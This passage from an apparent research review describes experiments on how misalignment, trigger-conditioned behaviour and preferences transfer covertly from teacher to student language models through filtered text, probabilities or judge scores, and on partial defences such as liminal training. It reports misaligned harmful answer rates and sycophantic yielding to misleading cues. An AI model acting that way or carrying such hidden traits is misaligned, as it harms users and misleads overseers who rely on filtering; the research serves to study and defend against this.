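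The students started from the same aligned chat model that the researchers had made the teacher from, and trained on 240 harmless prompts covering 29 topics. Some imitated the teacher's text, some matched its full probabilities on that text, and some wrote their own text while the teacher scored each token. For the two methods that use the teacher's text, another model first removed answers that looked harmful or incoherent. The table gives the share of test answers that a judge model rated coherent but misaligned.

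| Model | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-14B | OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 52.1% | 49.8% | 46.5% |
| Student, teacher's text | 29.8% | 27.1% | 26.3% |
| Student, teacher's full probabilities | 39.9% | 39.7% | 36.0% |
| Student, its own text scored by the teacher | 41.2% | 38.9% | 36.5% |

The last row is the most surprising, because the teacher wrote nothing. The student might have produced an occasional harmful answer that the teacher then rewarded. To check this, Askin and colleagues removed harmful answers from the student's text before each update. The results hardly changed (37.6% with the filter and 36.8% without it in Qwen), so the teacher's scores on harmless text were enough to produce the effect.

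The varied prompts were harmless, but they asked for the same four kinds of task as the test. Much less transferred when mathematics problems replaced them. In one comparison on Llama, students trained to match the teacher's full probabilities reached 71.5% with the varied prompts and 31.8% with mathematics, even though the mathematics set had over six times as many answers. The untuned model scored 6.7%. Practice at mathematics cannot explain the rise from 6.7% to 31.8%, because the teacher and student shared a base. If the teacher had been an unchanged copy of that base, its probabilities would have equalled the student's and the loss would have had no gradient.

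Full-probability training also allows the text and the supervision to come from different models. Askin and colleagues used this to test whether the text or the supervision determines where a student misbehaves. They made one Qwen model misaligned on medical tutoring and another on sports summaries, then had each teach on text from both models. They kept the prompts the same throughout.

| Teacher misaligned on | Text from the model misaligned on | Medical tutoring | Sports summaries | Medical advice | Finance tutoring |
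|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical tutoring | Medical tutoring | 65.2% | 25.8% | 74.8% | 45.2% |
| Medical tutoring | Sports summaries | 61.5% | 26.5% | 76.0% | 42.8% |
| Sports summaries | Medical tutoring | 5.0% | 19.5% | 20.8% | 5.8% |
| Sports summaries | Sports summaries | 8.5% | 24.5% | 22.2% | 10.5% |

Replacing the author of the text moved the figures by a few points, while replacing the teacher changed the whole pattern. Askin and colleagues conclude that the teacher determines the direction of the transfer and the data determines its size. Text from another model family worked almost as well, with students of a Qwen teacher averaging 62.4% when trained on Qwen's text and 58.9% when trained on Llama's. This conclusion applies to students that see the teacher's probabilities. In ordinary fine-tuning on text, the teacher influences the student only through the text, so researchers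 can't vary the teacher and the text separately.

The same method can also realign a misaligned student. Askin and colleagues distilled the original aligned model into misaligned students. On the varied prompts, the average rate of harmful answers fell from 75.3% to 0.4% in Llama and from 70.1% to 0.6% in Qwen. Training on an aligned teacher's probabilities lowered the rates to 3.3% and 0.4%, respectively, even when the training text consisted of the harmful answers that had originally misaligned the student.

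The student thus inherited alignment almost completely but misalignment only in part. Askin and colleagues suggest that the models' extensive safety training made it easier to return to alignment. The aligned teacher was also the model the student had diverged from, so the student only had to undo a recent change. As with the bilingual student's Korean, a low rate of harmful answers does not prove that the change is gone from the weights.

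### How specific is the inheritance?

Experiments that ask only about the teacher's favourite cannot reveal what else the student picked up. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, therefore tested each student on 30 possible answers, such as 30 colours. For a teacher with trait $z$ and an answer $z'$, they measured

$$\mathrm{SL}(z, z') = \mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\log \frac{p_{\text{student of } z}(z' \mid q)}{p_{\text{base}}(z' \mid q)}\right]$$

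where $q$ is a question such as "What's your favorite color?". The value is positive if training made the answer more likely. All students shared their teacher's base, and the 30 experimental conditions covered five models and several kinds of data, including numbers, program code and mathematics solutions.

The teacher's own trait gained more than all 29 competing answers in 24.7% of 900 cases, compared with about 3% expected if the gains had been random. Gains also concentrated on related answers in every condition. For example, a student of a teacher that loved emerald could shift more towards green than towards emerald.

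In one extreme case, the teacher favored vermilion. Early in training, the student's probabilities for red, scarlet, crimson and vermilion all rose by similar amounts relative to a control. By the end, the log-probability of red had risen by 10.89, or about a 54,000-fold increase in probability. The log-probability of vermilion had risen by only 0.16, so a test for vermilion alone would have shown almost no transfer.

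The earliest changes were similar across teachers. The base strongly favoured blue, and after 43 training steps blue had become less likely for students of 29 of the 30 colour-loving teachers. Students of different teachers diverged only later. This is another reason to compare students with controls as well as with the base.

Zhao and Zhong also took the change that each instruction made to the teacher's activations and added it to the base model. The answers that became more likely in the base model matched fairly well those that became more likely in the student, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.81 in twelve settings. One reading is that the student inherits a rough direction, and the shared base determines which words that direction favours. This would explain why vermilion came out as red, though the evidence is only a correlation.

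A student may not inherit its teacher's attitude towards a subject, as Amjith and colleagues found with students of a cat-hating teacher. Kim and Choi's *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested whether such attitudes transfer through reinforcement learning. The student wrote lists of invented words or numbers, and a judge model that favoured an animal scored each list by the probability it assigned to that list. Training then made the high-scoring lists more likely.

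The student never saw anything the judge wrote, yet its preference moved towards the judge's animal in 17 of 46 conditions. The effects were small, typically changing the relative probability of two animal names by a few per cent. When the judge's instruction said "hate" instead of "love", the judge's preference for larger or smaller numbers mostly stayed the same. In six conditions with reworded instructions, transfer occurred in five with "love", three with "hate" and two with a neutral mention of the animal. Much of the signal therefore came from the mention of the animal in the judge's instruction, and less from the attitude the judge was told to take towards it.

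A student can also inherit a disposition precisely. The student switched to French only when the right kind of name appeared. Its teacher had trained on thousands of examples of when to switch and when not to, whereas the colour-loving teachers got their preference from only a sentence in a prompt.

### Does the same base mean the same dispositions?

Two models with a common base have learned nearly everything from the same text, and fine-tuning is brief by comparison, which supports this inference. Itzhak and colleagues found that models' biases depend more on the base model than on the instruction data. Fine-tuning can also fail to remove behavior learned earlier, as with the image classifiers that kept relying on a planted box.

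A shared base does not by itself give two models the same dispositions. The simplest evidence is that a teacher can behave very differently from its own base. In the Llama comparison above, the misaligned teachers gave harmful answers 83.3% of the time, while the model they came from did so 6.7% of the time. Gupta and colleagues found similar gaps in ordinary products, where four developers' standard tuning turned models that rarely followed misleading cues into models that often did. If one model acquires a disposition after the split, we can't infer anything about the other from it until some training connects them.

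Even when a student and teacher share a base, how much the student inherits varies. When Yanagisawa and colleagues trained students on number lists from same-base teachers, the average animal preference rose by 9.1 points in Qwen2.5-7B, by 0.8 in Llama-3-8B and not at all in Qwen2.5-1.5B, and some individual preferences fell. The random seed also matters. When Itzhak and colleagues fine-tuned models on identical data with different seeds, the models' biases ranged from almost zero to clearly present.

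A common base makes it likely that two models start with the same dispositions and respond to later training in similar ways. It is therefore reasonable to expect the teacher and student to share a flaw that was in the base, but not one that the teacher acquired in its own later training.

### Is a different base safer?

If hidden traits pass best between models with the same base, a developer who distrusts a teacher could build the student on another one. Several failed transfers support this. Besides the Nemotron student, there are Blank and colleagues' failed pairings of Qwen and OLMo, in which the students named each animal as their favourite at these rates:

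| Student | Cat | Dog | Tiger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before training | 2.0% | 10.1% | 8.4% |
| Qwen, after training on OLMo's numbers | 1.2% | 5.2% | 2.6% |
| OLMo, before training | 1.5% | 11.9% | 11.3% |
| OLMo, after training on Qwen's numbers | 1.7% | 13.2% | 6.2% |

But the table compares the students with their untuned bases, not with controls. Training on numbers may itself make some animals less likely, as the large drops for tigers suggest, and such a drop could hide a small increase caused by the teacher.

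Kim and Choi also detected no transfer when the judge came from another model family. Those judges' scores varied with their preferred animal, but the lists they scored highly did not shift the student's preference. The same happened with some judges that shared the student's base but had learned their preference from different data. Such a mismatch can therefore block transfer even when the judge and student share a base, so the different base may not be the only reason transfer failed across families.

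Giving a student a different base from its teacher's does not always stop it from inheriting the teacher's traits. Tang and colleagues found that traits still transfer weakly through number lists and often strongly through the teacher's probabilities. They also transfer through ordinary filtered text. A different base reduces the risk most when the data are narrow and the student sees only the teacher's text.

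A new base also brings its own dispositions. Suppose a developer replaces a Llama base with Qwen2.5-7B to keep the student from inheriting a teacher's habit of agreeing with users' mistakes. In Gupta and colleagues' tests, the Llama base gave in to a misleading cue 11 times and the Qwen base 5,580 times. The student could therefore have the habit before distillation begins, even if changing the base removes one way it might have picked up the habit from the teacher.

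Changing base also rules out averaging the weights of teacher and student, so it may be better to keep the base and change the training. Yanagisawa and colleagues tested liminal training, which had done little in Kitkana and Arora's digit experiment, on language models:

$$L = L_{\text{imitation}} + \lambda(t)\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{base} \,\|\, \text{student})$$

The penalty's weight $\lambda$ is 1 for the first of three passes through the data and then falls steadily to zero. Across five models, the penalty reduced the average gain in preference for the teacher's favourite animal from 3.0 points to 0.2 with number lists, and from 3.3 to 0.9 with mathematics solutions. The students kept most of what they were meant to learn, improving on school mathematics problems by 22.2 points, compared with 23.0 without the penalty, although Llama-3-8B lost 7.3 points of its improvement. Applying the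 penalty only at the end of training worked less well.

Liminal training is only a partial defence. Gemma-3-4B still gained 4.1 points with mathematics solutions, compared with 13.3 without it. The method also does not protect against dispositions already in the base, because its penalty keeps the student close to the base's own behaviour.
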